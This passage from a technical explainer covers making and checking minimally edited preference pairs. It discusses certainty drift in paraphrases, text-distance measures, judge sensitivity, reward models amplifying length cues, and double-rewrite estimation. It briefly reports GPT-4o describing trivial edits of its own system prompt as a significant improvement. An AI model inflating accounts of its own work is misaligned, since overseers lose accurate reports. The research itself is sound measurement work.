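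The lost "perhaps" is part of a wider pattern. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models preserve the confidence of a claim when they rewrite it. Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, then picked the more certain sentence in each pair without being told which was the original. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. On a sample of 240 pairs, the judge's verdicts matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The raters agreed only weakly with each other, so small differences in certainty are partly a matter of opinion.

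Paraphrasing changed the degree of certainty in 37.5 to 64% of the scientific findings and 24 to 38% of the radiology sentences, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on the scientific texts. Four of the five models made tentative scientific findings more certain in 50 to 75% of cases, but weakened confident claims in only 20 to 50%. This difference suggests that the increases did not happen only because tentative claims have more room to rise than to fall.

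On average, 50.6% of scientific paraphrases expressed a different level of certainty from their source. Adding three instructions, the last of which was to preserve certainty, lowered this to 40.1%. The remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced, so certainty no longer drifted in one direction on average.

This drift can affect pairs that have nothing to do with uncertainty. For example, a reviser might edit the hedged accounting answer to follow "The AI should refer people to a human expert for major decisions". It might add a sentence about a career adviser but also change "should lead to a job" to "will lead to a job". If this happened across many pairs, the answers preferred for their referrals could also be more confident than their sources, and a model trained on the pairs would learn to overclaim. If the principle is about expressing uncertainty, the drift weakens edits meant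 to follow it and strengthens edits meant to violate it, so the two kinds of edit may not be equally strong.

### Why the two studies disagree about meaning

Van Nuenen concludes that rewriting mainly changes form, not content, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it changes meaning. One of van Nuenen's requests explicitly asked the model to preserve meaning, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues supplied comments that often called for changes of substance. The studies also used different kinds of text. A few words can reverse the thesis of an argumentative essay, but a story about a break-up is still recognisably the same story after its tone has changed.

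The measures differ even more than the tasks, although both studies turned texts into embeddings with the same family of small models. Van Nuenen found an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between a story and its rewrite, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. Almost any rewrite on the same subject would score well above random pairs. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising the same drafts. The models moved the essays' embeddings a long way in a common direction, while the students moved them much less and in many directions.

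The numbers themselves are compatible. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the distance between them follows from their cosine similarity:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\,(u\cdot v)}$$

A similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of about 0.55. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted their embeddings in two dimensions and report shifts of about 0.23 to 0.35 for the "minimal" request. If these are distances on the plot, the distances in the full space could be larger, because flattening the space can shorten distances but can't lengthen them. The same shift can therefore look small compared with the distance between a random pair and large compared with the shift from a careful human revision.

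A high similarity score is also weak evidence that an edit preserved the meaning. These embeddings respond strongly to subject matter, so an essay that swaps "perks" and "drawbacks" can still score high because it is still about self-driving cars. The stricter comparison is more useful for minimal-contrast pairs, since the clean accounting edit differs from its source by only a few words and a single reversed claim would spoil it.

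### When the source answer comes from a model

Van Nuenen's results suggest that a model's own answer would change less than a student's essay or a Reddit post. The models altered stories more when the originals were further from polished prose. The effect size for contractions was −1.15 for oral histories, −0.53 for Reddit posts and −0.11 for written recollections, which were already fairly formal. A chatbot's answer is probably even closer to the style the models produce, and it contains few typos to correct.

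Research on repeated revision supports this up to a point. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when a model revises a text repeatedly, the text quickly settles into a form the model prefers. A source answer from the same model might start near that form. But the wording can keep changing even when the style is stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its own system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour. The length settled at 200 to 300 words, yet about 30% of the distinct words were new in each version. The median Jaccard similarity between consecutive versions was 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the condition, close to the 43% for CLAIR's pairs. Many of the changes only swapped one adjective or section label for another, although GPT-4o described the result as a significant improvement.

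Later passes also seem to change the wording without achieving much. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information each revision added to answers on a question-answering test and found that nearly all of the gain came from the first revision. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they read successive revisions for harmfulness.

The certainty of a text can keep changing as a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. Belem and colleagues had each model do this, up to five times in all, and compared every version with the human original. Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first step, while changes in radiology sentences kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per word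 as the scientific findings, so the models had more of them to remove.

A chatbot's answer also addresses someone, whereas essays and stories rarely call for a compliment to the user, an apology, a disclaimer or a refusal. Neither study of human writing can therefore show how often a reviser adds them. The referrals to campus services in one of Bell and colleagues' revisions suggest that a reviser could. A developer who checked only the style markers above could miss the compliment in the over-edited accounting answer, because it adds no dashes and removes no contractions.

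People who edit model-written text leave much of its style in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded like their own. The edits moved the drafts toward each person's unaided writing, but the results were still closer in style to the model's text. Even so, participants rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as what they had written alone. The retained style would be useful in a minimal-contrast pair. It suggests that human editors could make the violating edits that a model refuses to write without making it obvious who wrote which answer.

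Human editors, however, may have a different bias about certainty. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covers clinicians who corrected AI-drafted medical notes. In the passages they replaced, they removed 6,990 hedging expressions and added 10,381, whereas most of the models in Belem and colleagues' study made claims more certain. The comparison is loose because clinicians know the patient, so an added "possibly" may correct a mistake, while a model that only has to paraphrase has no such reason to alter a claim.

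### Where the changes come from

One likely cause of unintended changes is that a reviser normally writes the whole answer again, so it can change the wording even of sentences that need no correction. If a model copied each word of a 200-word answer with 99% reliability and its slips were independent, it would copy only about 13% of answers without error ($0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$). Real slips cluster, so this calculation only illustrates how small deviations add up.

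Language models evidently favor certain wording systematically, and randomness is not the main problem. Models usually draw each word partly at random, but Belem and colleagues found that distortion of certainty rose by 9 to 20% when the models always chose the most probable word. Van Nuenen found nearly the same pattern of stylistic change at three levels of randomness. Neither study compared a full rewrite with an edit confined to marked words, so it is still unknown how much of the change comes from rewriting everything.

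The preference might come from training that rewards polished, helpful and confident answers. Van Nuenen's comparison of "improve" with "rewrite" rules out the simpler explanation that the models embellish because they are asked to make the text better. It doesn't test the effect of training, because all three models had already been trained this way. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which models came to prefer confident wording after training on human feedback, but that work involved question answering, not rewriting. They also suggest that models pick up conventions from their training texts, such as the confident style of science journalism. They did test whether a model strengthens the claims it believes, and found no meaningful correlation between its beliefs and its changes. A direct test of the training explanation would be to give a model the same rewriting task before and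 after training on human feedback.

The best-tested cause is the principle itself, which may bring in traits that nobody intended. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, edit their own answers to 100 ethical questions. Each edit was meant to make the answer more like a phrase such as "witty" or "value of freedom", which comes from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. The procedure had three steps:

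1. The researchers used the model's gradients to estimate which phrases push its writing in similar directions.
2. Human annotators said which of those similarities they would not expect.
3. The model edited its answers towards one phrase, and GPT-4 judged whether they had also become more like the other.

The control in the last step was an edit made without a phrase, so changes that the model makes in any edit should largely cancel out. For Llama, the predicted side effect appeared in 85.6% of comparisons on average, against 43.2% for unexpected pairs chosen without the gradients. Mistral's edits towards the "value of freedom" made answers more manipulative in 85% of cases and more unethical in 63%. Llama's edits towards humour made answers more demeaning every time.

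These figures exaggerate what an ordinary reviser would do, because the models are small and old, the researchers asked for edits that were as much like the phrase as possible, and they deliberately looked for pairs that would fail. The study shows that editing toward a widely accepted value can have side effects, but it doesn't measure how common they are. A narrow principle such as "The AI should say when it is unsure" allows fewer side effects than a broad value such as "freedom".

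Expressed uncertainty can also change in at least two ways, since a writer can sound less sure by adding hedges such as "probably" or by removing boosters such as "definitely". *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rewrote 504 research papers to sound more or less confident, and the rewrites changed both hedges and boosters. To separate the two, the researchers used fixed word lists to edit hedges or boosters alone. Adding hedges to the confident versions was enough to lower the scores that three AI reviewers gave the papers. In the accounting example, the clean violating edit removes the hedges, while the caricature also adds the booster "absolutely guaranteed". A model trained on such caricatures could learn to avoid boosters and still state uncertain forecasts as plain facts.

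## Measuring the intended change and the unintended ones

A developer has to check whether the edited answers changed in the target attribute and whether anything else changed. *Macro* measures these separately, as validity and minimality. A reviser that returns the source answer untouched makes a perfectly minimal edit but doesn't change the target attribute. To discourage this, *Macro* marks exact copies as rejected answers in its training pairs.

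### Distances between two texts

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, can count words instead of the characters used for CLAIR's pairs, as in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), which applies the measure to edited chatbot answers. Let $D(i,j)$ be the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the first $i$ words of the source into the first $j$ words of the edit. A program builds it up one word at a time:

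$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij}\}$$

The three options are deleting a word, inserting one, and pairing the two current words. The term $c_{ij}$ is 0 if those words match and 1 if they don't. The starting values are $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, and the last entry of $D$ is the distance between the full texts.

The clean edit of the accounting answer needs two substitutions and one insertion. The over-edited version needs those three operations plus 18 more insertions, 21 in total.

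Three operations matter more in a 17-word answer than in a 500-word one, so researchers usually normalise the distance by length. *Macro* divides by the length of the source, which gives $3/17\approx0.18$ for the clean edit and $21/17\approx1.24$ for the over-edited version. Dividing by the longer of the two texts keeps the result between 0 and 1 and gives 0.17 and 0.58. The two measures differ most for edits that add a lot of text, so readers need to know the divisor to interpret a published figure.

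*Jaccard similarity* compares the sets of distinct words $A$ and $B$ in the two texts:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The source answer has 16 distinct words and the clean edit has 18. They share 15 of the 19 words that occur in either, so their similarity is 0.79. The over-edited version shares the same 15 words with the source, but 35 distinct words occur in either, so the similarity is 0.43, which is also the average for CLAIR's pairs.

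The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* also takes account of how often each word occurs. Let $P(w)$ be the share of the source's words that are $w$, let $Q(w)$ be the same share for the edit, and let $M(w)$ be the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for texts with no words in common. It is 0.12 for the clean edit and 0.37 for the over-edited version. The result depends on the length of the texts and the base of the logarithm, so these figures are only roughly comparable with those for the students' essays in the previous section.

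The last common measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which should reflect meaning more than wording. Jiang and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a semantic distance. Nobody can calculate the similarity by hand for the accounting answers, because the embeddings come from a neural network and vary between networks.

### Where distances mislead

Two more versions of the accounting answer show the limits of counting words. The first ends "so the degree will not lead to a job". The second moves a phrase to the front: "Yes. In ten years firms will still need accountants, so the degree will lead to a job."

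| Version compared with the source | Word operations | Divided by source length | Jaccard similarity | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean edit | 3 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Over-edited version | 21 | 1.24 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| With "not" inserted | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Reordered | 6 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The version with the inserted "not" reverses the source's conclusion, yet it is closer to the source than the clean edit is on every measure. The reordered version makes the same claims as the source but needs twice as many operations as the clean edit. It scores perfectly on the last two measures because neither depends on word order. That can also be a fault, since "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" have different meanings but also have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and a divergence of 0.

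Embeddings don't reliably solve the problem. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, cite earlier research in which learned metrics underestimated how much a negation changes a sentence's meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a two-word change can alter the correct verdict on a text while a rewritten paragraph can leave it the same, so no threshold on edit distance can separate edits that change the verdict from edits that don't.

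Distances can't show what kind of change a reviser made, but they are still useful for catching wholesale rewriting and for comparing two revisers that edited the same source answers under the same principle.

### Scoring one attribute at a time

To find out what changed, a developer can score both answers in each pair on the target attribute and on a fixed list of other attributes. It is best to choose the list before looking at the edits, since a list chosen afterward will cover only the side effects someone has already noticed.

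Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o change answers along 15 attributes: avoidance of the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. This list is a starting point for measurement, since it would work equally well for scoring. For the principle about uncertainty, assertiveness is close to the target, and the other 14 are attributes that the revision might change unintentionally.

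The list should also include features known to correlate with people's ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with ratings of answers. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusal or disclaimer language with 2.14 fewer. These associations don't show that editing a feature would change ratings, but they suggest which side effects are most likely to be confounded with the label.

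Many features can be measured without a judge. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts headers, list items, bold text, code blocks and emoji with simple search patterns, and measures length in tokens. It also measures readability, and vocabulary diversity within a moving window of 50 tokens, which makes the diversity score less dependent on length. For tone, Abdulhai and colleagues used a published lexicon that links words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. A word list would miss a compliment phrased in neutral words, so traits such as flattery need a trained classifier or a judge.

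Let $s_a(y)$ be the score of answer $y$ on attribute $a$, $y_i$ the $i$-th source answer and $y'_i$ its edit. The standardised mean difference over $N$ pairs is

$$d_a=\frac{1}{\text{SD}_a}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s_a(y'_i)-s_a(y_i)\big],$$

where $\text{SD}_a$ is the standard deviation of the attribute among the source answers. Dividing by it puts words, emoji and judge scores on one scale. A good set of edits has a large $d_a$ for the target attribute and values near zero for the rest, apart from any changes that the principle requires.

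Averages can hide a problem when changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a dataset in which preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length, although the preferred answers are clearly longer in the subset about AI professors. Reporting results by topic, and giving the average size of the change as well as its direction, would reveal such cases.

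The scores for different attributes are also less independent than the list suggests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of judges, cites evidence that they implicitly weight different criteria and therefore score them inconsistently. If a judge rates a hedged accounting answer as less helpful than the unhedged one, the reviser may have removed something useful, or the judge may favor confident answers. The quickest way to tell is to read a sample of the pairs with the largest drops in score.

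### Predicting the preferred side from the wrong features

Attribute scores describe each feature separately. For training, it matters more whether all the irrelevant features together reveal which answer is preferred. A developer can test this by training a simple classifier on them:

1. Put the two answers of each pair in random order.
2. Calculate the difference between them on each irrelevant feature, such as length, formatting and warmth.
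3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these differences which answer is preferred.
4. Measure its accuracy on prompts that it did not see during fitting.

The model is $P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(w\cdot[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]\big)$, where $f(y)$ is the list of feature values and $w$ is the fitted weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that depends only on features the revision was not meant to change. Accuracy near 50% means that the tested features don't predict the label, though other features might.

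Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on five public label sets used to check judges. Predictors that used only surface form recovered 55 to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In RewardBench, the preferred answers were supposed to be no longer than the rejected ones, so that judges couldn't succeed by picking the longer answer. As a result, picking the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of the pairs. A developer who filters pairs to remove one cue should therefore rerun the test afterwards.

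High accuracy is harder to interpret for ordinary preference data, because people may prefer a longer answer for good reasons. *What Wins a Vote?* warns that length may reflect completeness, and that controlling for it can remove useful information about quality. In minimal-contrast pairs, differences in length should come only from required changes, but those changes alone can make the test fail. The clean accounting edit is one word longer than its source. If every complying edit adds a word, length predicts the label perfectly even though no edit contains an unnecessary change. Clean edits written by people would give a baseline for the unavoidable part of the accuracy.

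A developer can add the length difference to the regression as a control to check whether a feature predicts the label only because answers with that feature tend to be longer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this to estimate how much more often an answer wins when it has a given feature. For the over-edited accounting answer, this would help separate the effect of the compliment from the effect of the length it adds.

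### Why a small average difference can be a reliable cue

Suppose that source answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, and that edits add 3 words on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The standardised difference is $3/100=0.03$, which most readers would dismiss. But a model in training compares two answers to the same prompt, so the variation between prompts drops out and the consistency of the change within pairs matters instead. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the edited answer is longer in about 93% of pairs ($\Phi(3/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution). If the edited answer is always labelled as the better one, the rule "prefer the longer answer" would match the same share of labels.

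Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In their five sets, the cues appeared only when the predictors were given both answers in a pair, not one answer at a time. A second figure for each attribute, which divides by the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, is therefore worth reporting. In the example, that figure is 1.5 instead of 0.03.

Keeping the difference in length small doesn't protect against the cue either, because a reward model can give length a large weight. Suppose a model learned to assign a 90% probability to the longer of two answers being preferred when they differ by 3 words, and its score rose linearly with length. The score would rise by about 0.73 per word, so the 18 extra words in the over-edited accounting answer would add about 13 points, enough to outweigh almost anything else. Real models don't isolate length this cleanly, but they do amplify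 weak cues. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured how closely their scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt. They then balanced the data so that the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount, and repeated the training.

| Preference data | Accuracy of "the longer answer wins" | Correlation of reward with length | The same after balancing |
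|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human votes on long answers) | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD (answers to opposed prompts) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The length rule does barely better than chance on WebGPT, yet the reward model trained on that data followed length most closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the models' confidence stayed low on most training pairs, and that the pairs with high confidence, including those the models got wrong, mostly followed the length rule. The models may therefore have learned the rule from a small group of easy pairs.

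Balancing removed the correlation in two datasets but hardly affected it in the third, which comes from the method of Yang and colleagues and is the closest of the three to edited pairs. It also lowered the reward models' accuracy on all three, including a drop from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT. So a dataset can pass a test based on length alone and still produce a reward model that favours long answers, perhaps because other differences between the two sides correlate with length.

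Bharadwaj and colleagues report similar amplification for other features. They examined 2,500 of the training pairs behind several popular reward models. When just one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen it only 54.4% of the time, but the trained reward models preferred jargon much more often than people did. Across five features, a feature's correlation with the models' choices averaged +0.36, while its correlation with people's choices on the same edited pairs averaged −0.12. Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a cue further. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a model trained against a reward model that favoured length wrote answers substantially longer than any length difference in the preference data would suggest.

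Weak cues can also add up. If nine independent features each identify the preferred answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 73% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real features overlap, but cues can still combine, so a classifier that uses all the features is a better test than a list of separate correlations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which response was preferred in HH-RLHF, but the three together could still form a stronger cue.

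After training, a developer can check whether the model learned to rely on length by splitting the test pairs according to which answer is longer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of that paper's pairs. A model that relied on length would do well on those pairs and badly on the others. If every edit in a dataset adds words, however, there are no pairs with a shorter preferred answer to test on, so the developer has to write some complying answers that are shorter than their violating partners.

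### How well judges notice small edits

Attribute scores and pass-or-fail checks are only as reliable as the judge that produces them. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits strengthened the claim and should change a good judge's verdict. Others changed only register, formatting or word order and should have no effect. *Invariance* ($S$) is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *sensitivity* ($R$) is the share of claim-strengthening edits that change it. Both measures are needed because a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

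The researchers had each judge give a graded score and chose the cut-off themselves, so that they could compare judges at similar levels of invariance. On average, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity only 0.319. Sensitivity depended on the type of edit:

| Edit to the claim | Share of edits after which the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Extending it to another domain | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
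| Removing the conditions of the study | 37.9% |
| Presenting one observation as a standing fact | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |

An edit that violates the principle about uncertainty removes a hedge, which is also the most common kind of drift in Belem and colleagues' paraphrases. Judges missed this edit most often, although people had confirmed that every edit in the table made the claim stronger.

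If a share $\pi$ of edits has accidentally lost a hedge, such a judge flags a share $\pi R+(1-\pi)(1-S)$ of all edits. With $R=0.21$ and $S=0.945$, it flags 5.5% when no hedges are missing and 7.1% when one edit in ten has lost one. In a sample of 500, that is about 35 flags instead of 28, and chance could easily produce that difference. A low flag rate from this judge would therefore be almost no evidence that the edits preserved the original doubt.

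An overall similarity rating is no safer. Aksoy and colleagues asked seven judges to score pairs of Wikipedia passages that differed in one altered sentence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every judge deducted the most for an inserted "not", less for a swapped name, and the least for a swap of "and" and "or", but the size of the deductions varied widely between judges. When the passages had 15 to 19 sentences and the change was a negation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. A developer who kept every pair that GPT-5.6 Sol scored at 90 or more would keep nearly all the reversed claims, although the high scores are partly reasonable because nearly all the text is the same. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 also deducted up to 5 or 6 points more when the change came early in the passage.

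Giving the judge two identical texts is a useful check before relying on any score. Aksoy and colleagues tried a more formal method, in which Gemma 4 broke each passage into short factual statements and a program counted the matches. Identical passages scored only 58 on average, because the model extracted different statements each time. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length in 37 to 41% of comparisons, so the method could barely detect the changes.

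Judges do better when they see both versions and answer a narrow question. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two judges compared 529 pairs of restaurant reviews in which one version had been edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. The judges were asked whether each aspect was the same in both texts. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority in 92% of pairs, about as often as a single human rater did. Qwen3-32B agreed in 77 to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that people had not. An opinion about food is easier to spot than a missing "probably", so part of the improvement over Chen and colleagues' results may come from the easier task. Still, asking about one attribute with both texts side by side seems better than scoring each answer separately.

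The material a judge sees may matter more than the choice of judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) reached that conclusion in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* after varying only the material shown to three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They work for a company that sells AI products, so independent confirmation would help, but the advice is easy to follow. A judge of minimal edits should see the prompt, the principle and both answers.

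### Several judges and blind human checks

Requiring two judges to agree makes accepted pairs more reliable but discards many good ones. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, 83% of all the edits were correct according to the human labels, compared with 94% of those that both judges accepted. The filter also discarded half of the correct edits, although some of those had faults that the human labels didn't cover, such as poor fluency. Losing half may be acceptable because revisions are easy to generate, but the remaining half may not be typical. If judges accept obvious changes more readily than subtle ones, the filter will skew the dataset toward exaggerated examples.

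Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that models from one vendor share training data and methods, so their votes aren't independent. It also found that rewording the judge's prompt changed verdicts more than the judge's randomness did, especially when the prompt asked for a rating instead of a choice. Repeating one prompt therefore makes the verdicts look more stable than they are, and using two or three wordings would be more informative. The reviser and the judge should also come from different vendors, because errors can reinforce each other when language models both write and evaluate a text (*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, 2026).

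Disagreement among a judge's votes helps decide which pairs people should read. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a judge voted three times on whether two editing requests would lead to the same edit, and a person who couldn't see the votes answered the same question. The person agreed with the judge on 95% of the cases where the votes were unanimous, but on only two of the four where they were split. Four cases prove little, but split votes are so rare that sending them to a person takes little work.

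People should also read a random sample of the cases where all the judges agree, since they can all be wrong. Chen and colleagues set a good standard for this. One family of models wrote their edits, a second checked them, and a third judged them. Three annotators then labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which version was the edit, what kind of edit it was, or what any model had concluded. A majority of the annotators confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 edits meant to strengthen a claim. They did not confirm it in the other 42, about one in seven, even though those edits had passed the automatic check.

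The annotators also found an unexpected side effect. Some edits were meant only to add padding, but the reviser added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In the first batch of 46 edits, the majority of annotators judged that two thirds had changed how much the sentence claimed. Rewriting the reviser's prompt three times did not stop this, but an automatic check for a fixed list of such phrases reduced the rate to 11% in a new batch.

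The one remaining disagreement was about whether a more precise description changes the claim. One annotator thought it did in 32 of the 46 new cases, while the other two almost never thought so. Neither side was wrong, because the instructions had not covered that question. A similar question for the accounting answer is whether "a job" and "a job in accounting" amount to the same promise. A developer should settle such questions before asking people to count failures.

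If people read 100 random pairs and find no collateral change, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 random pairs with no such change. A model can learn from a consistent fault in a few percent of pairs, so the human sample is most useful together with the classifier test, which covers the whole dataset but only the features that someone thought to include.

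## Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

If developers can't stop a reviser from making unintended changes, they can try to put the same changes on both sides of a comparison. Reber and colleagues do this with the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), which measures how much one attribute of an answer affects a reward model's score. A language model rewrites each answer to reverse the attribute, then rewrites the result to restore it. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original answer's score. This *double rewriting* is a method for examining reward models, but it could also supply preference pairs.

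### Three estimators

Let $W$ be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect, which compares counterfactual answers:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. Reber and colleagues also define two narrower averages, one over answers that already have the attribute and one over answers that lack it. If the attribute is expressed doubt, the first measures how much reward hedged answers would lose if the hedge were removed, and the second measures how much unhedged answers would gain if one were added. The two can differ because a chatbot hedges on some questions and not others. A developer needs the second average to know whether a reward model would make an overconfident chatbot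 more candid about its doubts.

The naive estimator is the average score of answers with the attribute minus the average score of answers without it. If the hedged answers in a dataset are also longer, the estimated effect of hedging includes any effect of length on the score, and more data does not remove this bias.

The other two estimators use edits. Here $y$ is the source answer, $y'$ is $y$ edited to the opposite state, and $y''$ is $y'$ edited back to the original state.

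| Estimator | Source has the attribute | Source lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $R(x,y)-R(x,y')$ | $R(x,y')-R(x,y)$ |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | $R(x,y'')-R(x,y')$ | $R(x,y')-R(x,y'')$ |

Every cell subtracts the version without the attribute from the version with it. The estimate is the average over all the answers.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues split an answer into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that editing leaves alone, such as the topic and the language, and features $\xi$ that editing may disturb, such as grammar and word choice. They then make two assumptions:

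1. **The side effects add to the score without interacting with the target.** The score is a sum, $R=T(x,W,Z)+S(x,\xi)$. This fails if, for example, a compliment earns more in a confident answer than in a hedged one.
2. **The side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit.** Each edit draws a new $\xi$ at random from a distribution that depends only on how the reviser works.

Take a source answer that has the attribute. Let $\xi_0$ be its disturbable features, $\xi_1$ those of the first edit and $\xi_2$ those of the second. The two estimators give

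$$R(x,y)-R(x,y')=\big[T(x,1,Z)-T(x,0,Z)\big]+\big[S(x,\xi_0)-S(x,\xi_1)\big]$$

$$R(x,y'')-R(x,y')=\big[T(x,1,Z)-T(x,0,Z)\big]+\big[S(x,\xi_2)-S(x,\xi_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the attribute. In the double rewrite, the second bracket compares two draws from the same distribution, so it averages zero. In the single rewrite, it compares the source's wording with the reviser's, and that difference need not average zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimates are correct on average if scores are bounded and the prompts and answers are independent draws from one population. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ answers.

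For sources that lack the attribute, the single-rewrite error has the opposite sign. Single-rewrite estimates can therefore also be correct on average, but only if the two groups are the same size and gain equally from editing. Reber and colleagues constructed a case where the gains differ by adding typos only to film reviews that had the chosen attribute, "starts with a vowel". GPT-4o then edited the reviews and fixed typos without being asked. The table shows the scores of two reviews and the effects calculated from them.

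| Opening of the source | Source | First edit | Second edit | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see" | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| "My girlfriend once brought around" | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the two-point difference between the source and the first rewrite came from the typos. With only one rewrite, it would look like the effect of starting with a vowel, but the second rewrite starts with a vowel again and still scores −5.6. Since the source and the second rewrite both start with a vowel, the difference between their scores measures the effect of editing alone.

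In the second row, a side effect changes the meaning. To make the review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and when it reversed the edit, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites now say "ex-girlfriend", so this change can't affect the comparison between them, although neither is faithful to the source.

In another printed example, the second assumption does not strictly hold. GPT-4o corrected the first sentence of a review but left dozens of typos in the rest, so its edit was not a fresh draw. The side effects still canceled because the same typos remained in both edited versions, which scored 0.0618 and 0.0620. The estimator works as long as the disturbed features contribute equally to the two scores on average.

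### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of words with typos. A vowel at the start should not affect the score. The naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In a second test, the researchers used DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, as the reward model and estimated how a review's length affected its score. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews to vary the correlation between length and positive sentiment from none to perfect, where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation increased. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative. The second rewrite made only a small improvement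 in this test.

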